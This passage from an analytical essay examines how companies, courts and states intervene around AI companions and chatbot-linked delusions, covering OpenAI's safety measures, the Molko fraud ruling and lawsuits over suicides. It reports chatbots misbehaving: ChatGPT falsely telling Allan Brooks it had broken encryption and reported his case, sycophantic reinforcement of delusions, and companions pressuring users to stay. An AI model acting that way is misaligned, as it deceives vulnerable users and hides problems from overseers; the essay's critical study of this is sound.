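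OpenAI had suspended his account on April 8. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it suspended until a hearing on May 6. He also told OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

Doe had strong standing because she wanted protection for herself. She didn't need to show that ChatGPT had overpowered the man's judgment, or that he would be better off without it. The procedure was weaker because the man wasn't a party to the case. The only objection on his behalf came from OpenAI, which was defending itself and had already suspended him. Its lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, the 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law keeping registered sex offenders off social media, and argued that a total ban would be too broad.

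Volokh notes that OpenAI could have chosen to cut the man off without raising a constitutional problem, but a court that orders it to do so may be restricting the man's speech. Volokh accepts that someone in jail or under a commitment order can lose such access, but he is less sure that a judge can take it away through an emergency order in somebody else's lawsuit.

Because the man was absent, he also couldn't respond to the evidence. Doe's application listed a chat called "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning. After looking at the exhibits, Volokh thought the title probably referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus, though he called this guesswork. A lawyer for the man could have raised this before the judge ruled. The suspension was to last only about three weeks, which limited the harm a mistake could do, but nobody can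 undo the disclosure of his logs.

### What OpenAI does now

The company behind an AI companion can change a relationship for one user or for millions overnight, without entering anyone's home or getting a court's approval. It has some right to do this, because it runs the product, users accept its terms, and it bears some responsibility for how the product affects them. It may have the full conversation, but it knows almost nothing else about the user's life. It also has conflicting incentives, because attached users keep paying while a publicised tragedy brings lawsuits. It may therefore intervene too little with a lonely subscriber and too much with one who looks like a legal risk.

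OpenAI has described several kinds of intervention, and the least visible is rerouting. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. Some GPT-4o users reacted strongly when testing began. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement posted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He said the switch might happen when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". That category is much broader than acute distress and would cover much of what Ruth tells her companion.

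In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had also trained ChatGPT not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that might reflect distress, and to encourage human contact when someone says they prefer talking to AI. The updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 97% of the time, up from 50%, on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The score measures how well the model followed OpenAI's policy, not whether users ended up better off.

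Delusional spirals are especially hard to catch because they are long. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. The October figures included an estimate of over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations about self-harm, but none for delusions.

Since May 2026 ChatGPT has also been able to carry warnings from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes when a chat suggests a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and in its own tests they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct them. If a note recorded a novelist's plot as a real plan, ChatGPT could respond to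 her more cautiously for weeks without her knowing why.

Trusted Contact is the least intrusive of these measures because it works only if the user sets it up. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. Trained staff then review the case and aim to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that mentions self-harm and suggests checking in with the user. The message contains no chat details. The user can remove the contact at any time.

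This is close to an advance instruction, but a narrow one. Omar could name his sister, but she wouldn't get a message about him after three sleepless nights and a belief in his mission unless he also talked about harming himself. Daniel's payments wouldn't trigger a message either. The feature would be much more useful to both men if OpenAI let users choose which signs they want someone to hear about.

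OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents can link their account to a teenager's and adjust its settings. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress. OpenAI also uses automated tools to flag accounts for possible violence, and trained staff read the flagged activity in context. They may dismiss the concern, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

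| OpenAI's practice | What sets it off | The user's say |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | Acute distress, or sensitive and emotional topics | Can ask which model is active |
| Safety summary | Signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others | None described |
| Trusted Contact alert | Serious concern about self-harm, after human review | Opts in, and can opt out |
| Alert to parents | Possible acute distress in a linked teenager | None over a particular alert |
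| Ban | Breach of the usage policies | Can appeal |
| Referral to police | Imminent and credible risk to others | None described |

Two cases from 2026 show why it matters where OpenAI sets the threshold for a referral. In May it told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports that police found he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years of probation.

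In the other case, OpenAI didn't call the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Canadian police say she killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February, when she was 18. OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

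Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it should refer many more people, because they don't know how many other users looked equally dangerous in June 2025 and went on to do nothing. OpenAI wouldn't tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it had reported, so outsiders also can't work out how often a referral leads police to someone harmless. Publishing the number of referrals, and how many the police found justified, would let others judge OpenAI's threshold for referral without identifying anyone.

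OpenAI was less attentive when a user asked for help himself. Allan Brooks wrote to its support staff, offering full transcripts and saying he feared that others might be less lucky. Adler found that Brooks explained himself three times and never got a reply that engaged with the details. One reply suggested giving the bad answers a thumbs-down.

### The power to rewrite a companion

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues that companies' power is a problem even when they use it well. In his view, the norms of personal relationships presuppose that each party's contributions come from that party, that no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves, and that no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship continues.

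Two friends meet all three conditions, and so do a child and her nanny. The parents can set the nanny's hours or dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else. A user and an AI companion meet none of the conditions, because the company specifies the companion's manner, can rewrite it overnight, and can put a new model behind the same name and chat history.

Lange doesn't think this power is wrong in itself, since a novelist has it over characters that readers love. It becomes wrong when the company also designs the product to invite the trust that people place in a friend or partner. His argument has five steps:

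1. Someone who deliberately leads others to rely on her takes on obligations about that reliance.
2. Companies use memory, warmth and personal attention to make users expect commitment from a companion, safety in confiding in it, and an answer when it treats them badly.
3. Those expectations presuppose a partner inside the relationship who controls her own conduct and can answer for it.
4. The company controls the companion's conduct from outside, and the companion can't answer for the company's decisions.
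5. The company therefore invites expectations that its design cannot meet, which wrongs the user, although a weightier reason may justify it.

Lange illustrates the fourth step with Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Christian can't answer for those words, because they aren't his. If Roxane found out, she would know whom to blame, but talking to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano. Replika's users were in a similar position in February 2023. They could complain to their companions about the sudden coldness, but the companions hadn't decided to become cold.

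The obvious objection is that users bought a changeable product, since the terms of service allow updates and everyone knows that a company makes the app. Lange answers that terms of service don't cancel obligations that conduct has created. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't escape those obligations by citing a clause that denies any special relationship. He adds that companies design companions precisely so that users' knowledge that a company makes the app won't govern how they engage with it.

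I think the reply rebuts part of the argument. What someone can reasonably expect depends on what others have told her. If Ruth's companion reminded her every few months that the company might change it or close it, she could go on loving it, but she couldn't fairly say that the company had promised her permanence. The adviser's case shows that an obscure clause isn't enough, but it doesn't settle whether a plain, repeated warning would be.

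But a user who agrees to changes hasn't agreed to every possible change, just as a tenant who lets the landlord make repairs hasn't agreed to come home to a different flat. The purchase gives a company no reason to withhold notice, refuse to export someone's records or make a major change overnight when it could wait a month. The reply therefore weakens the charge that every update betrays the user, but the company still has most of its practical duties.

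I think Lange's third step asks too much. He holds that even a company's public apology, or its decision to reverse an update, can't repair the relationship, because neither comes from within it. He may be right, but it is unclear how much Ruth loses as a result. If the company signed an enforceable promise to keep her companion unchanged for five years, she could hold the company to account. That would probably be worth more to her than an apology in the companion's voice, which the company could also script.

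Lange himself proposes outside constraints of this kind, though he thinks they can only reduce the problem. A companion shouldn't say "I'll always be here for you" unless the company will honor what that implies. Independent reviewers should examine updates that affect established relationships. Users should get notice, time to opt out, and a copy of their history that they can take elsewhere. His objection wouldn't apply to a companion that ran on the user's own computer, under her control. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* makes similar demands on the simpler grounds that developers owe a duty of care to people who may invest emotionally or financially in a companion.

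A company may still intervene. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter people so much that the company withdrew it within days, using the same power it had used to impose the update. If OpenAI could have stopped ChatGPT from reassuring Brooks in the first week, it should have, however attached he was to the character he called Lawrence. On Lange's account, a good enough reason can outweigh the duty to the user but doesn't remove it. A company that has to act at once still owes an explanation afterwards.

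His argument also applies, in a weaker form, to systems such as ChatGPT that people turn into companions on their own. A company that foresees this should either steer users away or accept the obligations that follow from letting them stay. OpenAI steers users away through its models' trained replies. But for someone who already has a partner on ChatGPT, that steering is itself a revision by an outsider. Rerouting is even closer to what Lange describes, since one model stops and another answers in the same conversation. A visible notice at the moment of the switch would take very little effort and would keep the user from wondering what she had said wrong.

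Some users keep records, compare versions and look for alternatives in case the company changes their companion. Lange points out in a footnote that this may be a rational response to a company that can rewrite the companion whenever it likes, though relatives may read it as a symptom of dependence.

### When the AI system steps in

An AI system's standing to intervene comes entirely from the permission of the user and the company, though it is often the only party present when someone asks at three in the morning whether he is going mad. It can disagree, refuse to continue a story or suggest sleep, as a friend could, and the user can close the app. Its main weakness is that it has only the user's messages to go on, so it can't check whether Omar has slept or whether Daniel's new server exists.

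A chatbot also has to be truthful about what it can do. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported his case, and Adler mentions another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Someone who thinks he has already reported the problem may stop looking for a person who will listen.

An agent with access to Daniel's email could write to his brother about the payments. I don't think it should unless Daniel has agreed to such messages in advance. He gave it access to run errands, and if it used that access to report on him, it would be acting on a partial record with no human check. If it detects a danger to someone's life, passing the case to trained reviewers, as OpenAI's systems do, is safer than deciding alone whom to call.

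### The state and freedom of thought

The state can do more than anyone else on this list, including use force, so it faces the strictest limits. The main international rule is Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined. The article gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and forbids coercion that would impair anyone's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice.

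Under the article, a state may limit how people manifest a religion or belief if the limit is set by law and is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. The state may not limit the belief itself, even in a national emergency. The UN committee that supervises the treaty reads "belief" broadly and doesn't confine it to traditional religions. Spiralism and Daniel's view that his chatbot is conscious would probably both qualify. The article would not protect fraud committed in the name of either.

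In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, reported to the General Assembly on freedom of thought, a right that courts had rarely examined. He proposed that the right has four elements: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should maintain conditions in which people can think freely.

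"Impermissibly" is hard to define, because anyone who makes an argument is trying to alter someone's thoughts. Shaheed suggested considering whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed, whether the influencer had much more power, and whether the influence did harm. A companion that pleads with a user not to leave does badly on most of these criteria. A secret programme to correct the user's beliefs would do badly on at least the first three, even if it left her better off. The right therefore counts against manipulating users to help them, as well as against manipulative products.

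The treaty binds governments, which must also protect people from private coercion, but it gives Ruth no direct claim against an app company. When the United States ratified it in 1992, it declared that the main articles were not directly enforceable in its courts, so American users have to rely on the First Amendment. Shaheed's report is influential but not binding.

The state's own interests are also a reason for caution, because a government that treats an unwelcome belief as a symptom doesn't have to answer it. In the 1970s, Soviet psychiatrists hospitalised dissidents for "sluggish schizophrenia", a diagnosis that could cover a stubborn wish to reform society. Under Article 18, a state can regulate products, prosecute threats, pay for voluntary care and detain people who are seriously ill, but it can't run a programme to persuade adults in its custody that chatbots aren't conscious.

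### Misuses to expect and safeguards against them

People will probably first misuse the label "AI psychosis" against each other in divorces, because a spouse can win money or time with the children by showing that the other parent is unwell. Chatbots already figure in such disputes. In Futurism's *Poison Tongue*, a woman describes how her former partner would put ChatGPT on speaker during their arguments and get it to agree. They are now fighting over custody.

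Lawyers have begun to discuss the label too. Divorce.law, a legal marketing site, says that a California parent who shows "AI-induced psychosis" could face scrutiny in a custody evaluation. A lawyer quoted in Briefly's *AI Relationships Are on the Rise. A Divorce Boom Could Be Next* thinks judges would probably question the judgment of a parent who has intimate discussions with a chatbot. These are still predictions, since no published custody ruling seems to have depended on the label yet. In the closest documented allegation, Doe said that the chatbot's user had written the false diagnoses of her.

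The safeguard here is an independent evaluator, whom the court should choose and who should assess whether the children are safe, fed and at school. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a chatbot caused a parent's condition. Divorce.law says the question for the court is how the parent's AI use affects parenting. The court may have no reason for concern if a father talks to an AI girlfriend after the children are asleep, but it should be concerned if he keeps them up until midnight to listen to her.

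Another prediction is that people will treat belief in AI consciousness as an illness in itself. OpenAI counts "isolated delusions" among the less severe signals it looks for, but doesn't say in its announcement whether these include a sincere belief that ChatGPT is conscious. A relative or doctor who finds the belief absurd could easily decide that it is a delusion.

Someone facing detention or the loss of legal control over his affairs on such grounds needs his own lawyer, not one chosen by his family or the company. The lawyer's job is to argue for what the client wants, even if it seems unwise. She could ask the doctor what would remain of Daniel's diagnosis if he had never mentioned consciousness. Any order should expire on a fixed date unless someone proves the case again, so that a hurried mistake doesn't become permanent. In an emergency such as Omar's, the doctor should come first,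 and the lawyer within a few days.

Private chats are already being disclosed in court. Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in 12 American cases over two years, and the real number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't present everything they obtain. In one case, a teenager identified as R.K.C. sued social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including one in which he tried to understand something his father had said. Other young people with similar claims may now hesitate to sue.

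Governments are asking for more data too. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process, or when the company believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. But police often get the chats from the user's own phone, because most people agree when an officer asks to look.

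Altman has argued that conversations with chatbots should have legal protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to treat a fraud suspect's chats with Claude as privileged. Complete secrecy would go too far, since it could have protected Zhou's threats. A better rule is to use the least restrictive means that is effective. In Doe's case, an independent examiner could have searched the logs for threats and plans concerning her and given those passages to her lawyers. She needed to know whether he was planning to hurt her, but she probably didn't need to see the rest of his chats.

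Commercial rescue services for AI users are also a prediction, and there seems to be no documented case of anyone seizing an adult over a chatbot for a fee. But frightened relatives will pay, as parents once did, and anyone can advertise as a rescuer online without qualifications. The most important safeguard is a ban on payment by result. A counsellor who is paid only if Daniel gives up his belief has a reason to keep pressing after Daniel says no, and to accept that Daniel has changed his mind without asking whether he means it. The counsellor should be paid the same if Daniel ends the meeting after ten minutes, and someone else should decide whether Daniel needs help at all.

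Because companies make mistakes, people should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. OpenAI does allow appeals against bans, but the Doe case suggests that these can go badly wrong. According to her complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down. A human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored his access and apologised. When Doe later reported him for stalking her, she says, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Doe needed a way to challenge OpenAI's decisions too, as he had.

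## Suing or regulating the company instead of acting on the user

Doe sued OpenAI rather than her former boyfriend. A lawsuit against a company, or a law about its product, can change what a chatbot does to people without anyone confining, treating or arguing with them. This approach also seems to avoid the second premise of the argument for intervening, since nobody has to show that Ruth's love or Daniel's belief is not really their own. In 1988 California's highest court let two former members of the Unification Church sue the church.

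### Recruits who asked and got a false answer

The Supreme Court of California decided *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* in 1988, after the American Psychological Association had filed and then withdrawn a brief in the case. In January 1979 David Molko, who was 27 and had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar exam, was waiting at a bus stop in San Francisco when two men invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection. They said no, although both were members of the church and were trying to recruit him.

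That night Molko took a van to the group's farm at Boonville, expecting a rest in the country. He found exercise, lectures and discussions from morning to night, and a member went with him wherever he walked. On the second day he asked another member whether the group was linked to a religious organisation, and she also said no. When he wanted to leave, members told him that a bus left at three in the morning and urged him to stay. On the twelfth day one of them named the church and explained that they had withheld the name because people who had heard bad things about it wouldn't listen if they knew. Molko was angry and confused, but he stayed, later gave the church $6,000 and became a member.

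Recruiters approached Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, while she was changing buses in the same city that June. At Boonville she asked a camp director whether the group were "Moonies", and he said they weren't. She learned the truth 22 days after the recruiters first spoke to her. Both sets of parents eventually hired deprogrammers, who abducted Molko and Leal from the street. The two then left the church and sued it.

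### Why the court let them sue

The trial judge had ruled for the church without a trial, so the justices had to read the evidence in Molko and Leal's favour. Fraud in California requires a false statement or concealment, knowledge that it is false, an intention to make someone rely on it, justifiable reliance, and damage. On appeal, the church disputed only reliance. It argued that both recruits had learned the truth before they formally joined, so they couldn't have joined because of the lie. Molko and Leal replied that by then coercive persuasion had left them unable to say no. Six of the seven justices held that a jury should decide whether that was true.

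Writing for the majority, Justice Stanley Mosk treated experts' disagreement about brainwashing as a reason for a trial, without finding that brainwashing exists. Two years later, the judge in *Fishman* applied a different test and cited much the same disagreement as a reason to keep the theory out of court.

According to Molko and Leal, the recruiters lied because of a doctrine called "Heavenly Deception", though the church denied holding it. The majority therefore had to consider religious freedom. American law protects religious belief absolutely, but a state may burden religious conduct if it has a strong enough reason and no less restrictive means. Mosk thought liability for fraud would close at most "one questionable avenue for bringing new members into the Church". Members could still worship, preach and live together. He concluded that making brainwashing a crime, letting families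 deprogram converts, or requiring recruiters to obtain informed consent would each burden religion more than letting deceived people sue.

The lower courts had thought *Katz*, the ruling against the parents' conservatorships, barred the claim. Mosk disagreed for two reasons. The parents in *Katz* wanted to remove current believers from their church and change their beliefs against their will, whereas Molko and Leal had already left and wanted compensation. The judge in *Katz* also had to decide whether a believer's faith was genuine when she insisted it was. Molko and Leal agreed that their faith had been sincere, so no court had to question it.

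The justices unanimously rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment. She admitted she had been free to leave, but said she stayed because she came to believe that leaving would damn her family. The justices held that threats of divine punishment are protected speech. They allowed her claim for emotional distress to go ahead, but only as far as it rested on the deception.

Molko also asked for his $6,000 back, arguing that the church had obtained it through undue influence by exploiting its hold over him. The majority sent this claim to trial too, noting that courts had occasionally set aside gifts to religious advisers when the evidence was particularly strong.

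### The dissent

Justice Carl Anderson doubted that the lie had caused Molko or Leal to join. In his view, Molko stayed because he was curious and liked the people, Leal stayed because the group gave her the affection she was missing, and both kept thinking for themselves. Molko, for example, threatened to hit a member who was following him, doubted that Moon was the Messiah, and never told the church about several thousand dollars of savings.

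Anderson's second objection was that the church had already conceded the lie, so the main question left for a jury was whether indoctrination had overpowered two converts. The court in *Katz* had ruled out that inquiry. The experts' signs of coercive persuasion included isolation, separation from family and intolerance of criticism, and Anderson pointed out that all three are found in monasteries and respectable churches.

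He seems right about what the jury would have had to decide. After the twelfth day Molko knew who the recruiters were, so any claim about his joining depended on the disputed theory of thought reform. But the church got him to stay for the first twelve days by lying to him when he had twice asked a direct question, and a jury could find this without judging Moon's teachings or Margaret Singer's psychology. Damages for twelve lost days would be small, but the principle behind them is sound, and narrower than the ruling. A court can judge a lie about who is influencing someone, or why, without judging the belief that results.

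### Deception by something that admits to being a machine

Most AI companions don't hide that they are programs. Ruth has always known that hers is one, so she wasn't lied to in quite the way Molko was at the bus stop.

ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that its programs had broken encryption and that it had reported his case to OpenAI. Anyone with access to the records could show that both claims were false. A court could treat these statements as deception without deciding whether Brooks was ill or whether his ideas about mathematics deserved respect.

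A company can also hide how a companion's affection serves its interests. Molko knew that he was talking to people, but not whom they worked for. Similarly, Ruth could know that she is talking to software without knowing that the company had tuned its goodbyes to keep her online. If a company did this and concealed it, it would be acting much like the church's recruiters. Telling her plainly would remove the deception, but it might not remove the pressure to stay.

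"I miss you" is harder to classify because, to call it a lie, a court would have to decide that the system has no feelings, which comes uncomfortably close to ruling on Daniel's belief. The court could more safely ask whether the company designed the message to stop users from leaving and whether it told them so.

Fraud also requires that someone knew the statement was false, as the church's recruiters did. Nobody at OpenAI decided to tell Brooks that ChatGPT had reported his case, and a court would struggle to say what ChatGPT knew. This is probably one reason people suing AI companies rely so much on product liability and negligence, which don't require a lie. It is easier to judge whether a company's advertising is deceptive, because people wrote it and can say what they knew.

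### The lawsuits so far

By the end of 2025, families and users had brought at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, according to Frances and Pierre (2026). The suits concerned six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide.

In the best-known of the early cases, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case while giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* adds that the defendants settled four similar cases. The settlements may have helped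 the families, but they produced no verdict on whether a chatbot had caused a death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm the same way. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn users, each under both negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, they wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, explains that they would instead argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

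The first large group of cases about delusions followed on November 6, 2025. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), from one of the two organisations that brought them, says that the plaintiffs included survivors of delusions and relatives of people who had killed themselves. The survivors alleged harms that included debt, damaged careers and involuntary hospitalisation.

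Brooks was one of the seven plaintiffs. His *Amended Complaint* (2025) says that ChatGPT was a useful tool for nearly two years until the product changed without warning, and that in May 2025 it manipulated him into delusions. OpenAI could dispute the word "delusions", since Brooks's own therapist did not think he had been clinically delusional. But like Molko, Brooks has given up the belief himself and is asking for compensation, so nobody has to overrule what he says about his own mind.

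In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so one judge could manage them together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Brooks's case among the twelve. The order is procedural and doesn't endorse the claims.

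Causation will be harder to prove when the user was already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder and intense delusions when he told ChatGPT about them. He says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A jury would have to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the illness, which psychiatrists can rarely do with confidence.

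In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after months of talking to ChatGPT. His estate says ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI faces a state case about his mother's death and a federal case about his. In another procedural ruling, in April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt the federal case in favour of the state one, doubting that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

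State governments have taken an approach closer to Molko's. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and build dependency. To prove the first charge, a state can compare what the company told parents with what its staff knew. The second charge requires much more evidence of intent, because a model can become sycophantic without anyone planning it.

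None of the suits against OpenAI seems to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

### Free speech

The most informative ruling came in Garcia's case before it settled. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output counted as speech. She let the product liability claims continue insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of legal slides, explains that if a chatbot is a product, plaintiffs can use established law on defective designs and missing warnings, and may win punitive damages. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, though, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

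Other judges will soon have to consider the First Amendment defence. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

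Conway's distinction resembles the one in *Molko*, where recruiters could be liable for lying about their identity but not for warning of damnation. The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots, because much of a chatbot's design consists of what it tends to write. An age check or a limit on session length is plainly design, but sycophancy is both design and content.

One way to keep the distinction is to ask what a finding of liability would punish. If a jury found a chatbot defective for telling Daniel that machines may be conscious, it would punish an idea that some serious people hold. But the chatbot may also have told him that his last payment had moved its mind to a safer server, and a verdict based on that would punish a false statement about a product. Neither verdict would stop Daniel from believing in machine consciousness.

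### Laws on AI companions

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that is, among other things, "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (quoted in Winston & Strawn, 2025). This wording seems broad enough to cover many uses of ChatGPT, which matters because most people who use AI for companionship use general-purpose systems. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

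New York's companion law has been in force since November 5, 2025. It requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. Companions must also tell all users, including adults, that they are not human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

These reminders are easy to provide and harmless, but they correct a mistake that few people in AI relationships make. When Micky Small went to the beach, she was expecting to meet a person ChatGPT had promised her. She would not have learned that this person didn't exist from a reminder that ChatGPT was not human. Neither law forbids an AI companion from pleading with an adult who is trying to leave.

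The European Union's AI Act comes closer to that problem. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

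This test uses versions of the first and third premises, influence and harm, but applies them to a product. A regulator could act against a companion that threatens suicide when people try to leave, without declaring any user incompetent. Ordinary flattery would be harder to act against. A company could say nobody made its model sycophantic on purpose, and a regulator would still have to connect the flattery to a harmful decision.

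China's ban on services that induce emotional dependence is broader. A draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user talked explicitly about suicide, a staff member would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

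Helping someone who says they plan to kill themselves is easy to defend, but the duty to assess every user's dependence is hard to defend because it makes a law about products require intervention on users again. A company would have to judge which attachments are excessive and then act on the people who have them, without any independent examination, and it could be fined for doing too little.

### Adults who want to keep their companions

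A law that regulates companies can still end Ruth's relationship with her AI companion. Alibaba didn't examine its users before it removed Qwen's companions, so a contented widow like Ruth would have lost hers along with everyone else. Banning emotional dependence is especially risky for people like her, because most love involves dependence and would have to be eliminated too.

Lawsuits could have a similar effect. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say that chatbots' human-like manner, long conversations and memory for personal details encourage emotional bonds. Plaintiffs can describe these features as defects, but they are also what Ruth likes about her companion. If juries agree with the plaintiffs, a cautious company may remove the features for everyone. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months after agreeing to settle with Garcia. The timing doesn't show that the lawsuits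 caused the bankruptcy, but damages large enough to close a company would also take companions away from users who had no complaint.

Before banning a kind of companion, a legislature should compare alternatives, as Mosk did, and ask whether a smaller burden would achieve the same thing. Banning guilt-inducing goodbyes or false claims to have contacted someone would leave Ruth's relationship almost untouched. If a product has to close, requiring notice and a complete export would reduce the harm but not remove it.

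### More monitoring, or less knowledge

Liability can also give companies a reason to read more conversations. Edelson (2026), a plaintiffs' law firm, says it filed seven suits in April 2026 for families of the victims at Tumbler Ridge over OpenAI's decision not to alert the police. If the families win, every AI company will have a reason to report more users, including many who would never have hurt anyone.

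Companies could also react in the opposite way. Part of OpenAI's defence in the Florida case is that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. If companies are liable only for dangers they have noticed, they can protect themselves by doing less to look for them. A court could limit both incentives by asking whether the company took reasonable precautions, and by not treating every flagged conversation as a warning it should have passed on.

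Much of what went wrong for Brooks could be fixed without monitoring users. Before releasing a model, OpenAI could test on simulated users whether it reports results it never obtained or keeps reassuring someone who repeatedly asks whether he is deluded. New York's requirement that companies detect suicidal thoughts does mean software must examine real conversations, but the software can show a helpline number without sending the chat to a human reader.

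Acting against the company also justifies a lower standard of proof than confining a user does. If a jury wrongly finds a product defective, the company loses money and can appeal, while its users keep their liberty. Users could still lose a product they value, so a judge should want stronger evidence to shut down a companion than to require a warning.

### People already in danger

Courts usually decide these claims long after the harm. Molko met the recruiters in January 1979, and the Supreme Court of California ruled in October 1988 that he could have a trial. Brooks sued months after he had worked out the truth, and the Raines sued after their son had died.

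Emergency orders are faster. Doe's lawyer told Bloomberg that the judge had needed less than one business day to issue one. But that order, though addressed to the company, cut off a particular user, so it was an intervention on him.

Many of the lawsuits that might help also have no one to bring them. Daniel won't sue over a belief he still holds, and his brother probably can't sue for him while he has capacity. If Daniel ran an open model on his own computer, there might be no company that could change it. If Omar has gone three nights without sleep, a better-designed chatbot next year won't help him now, and his sister should still call the doctor.
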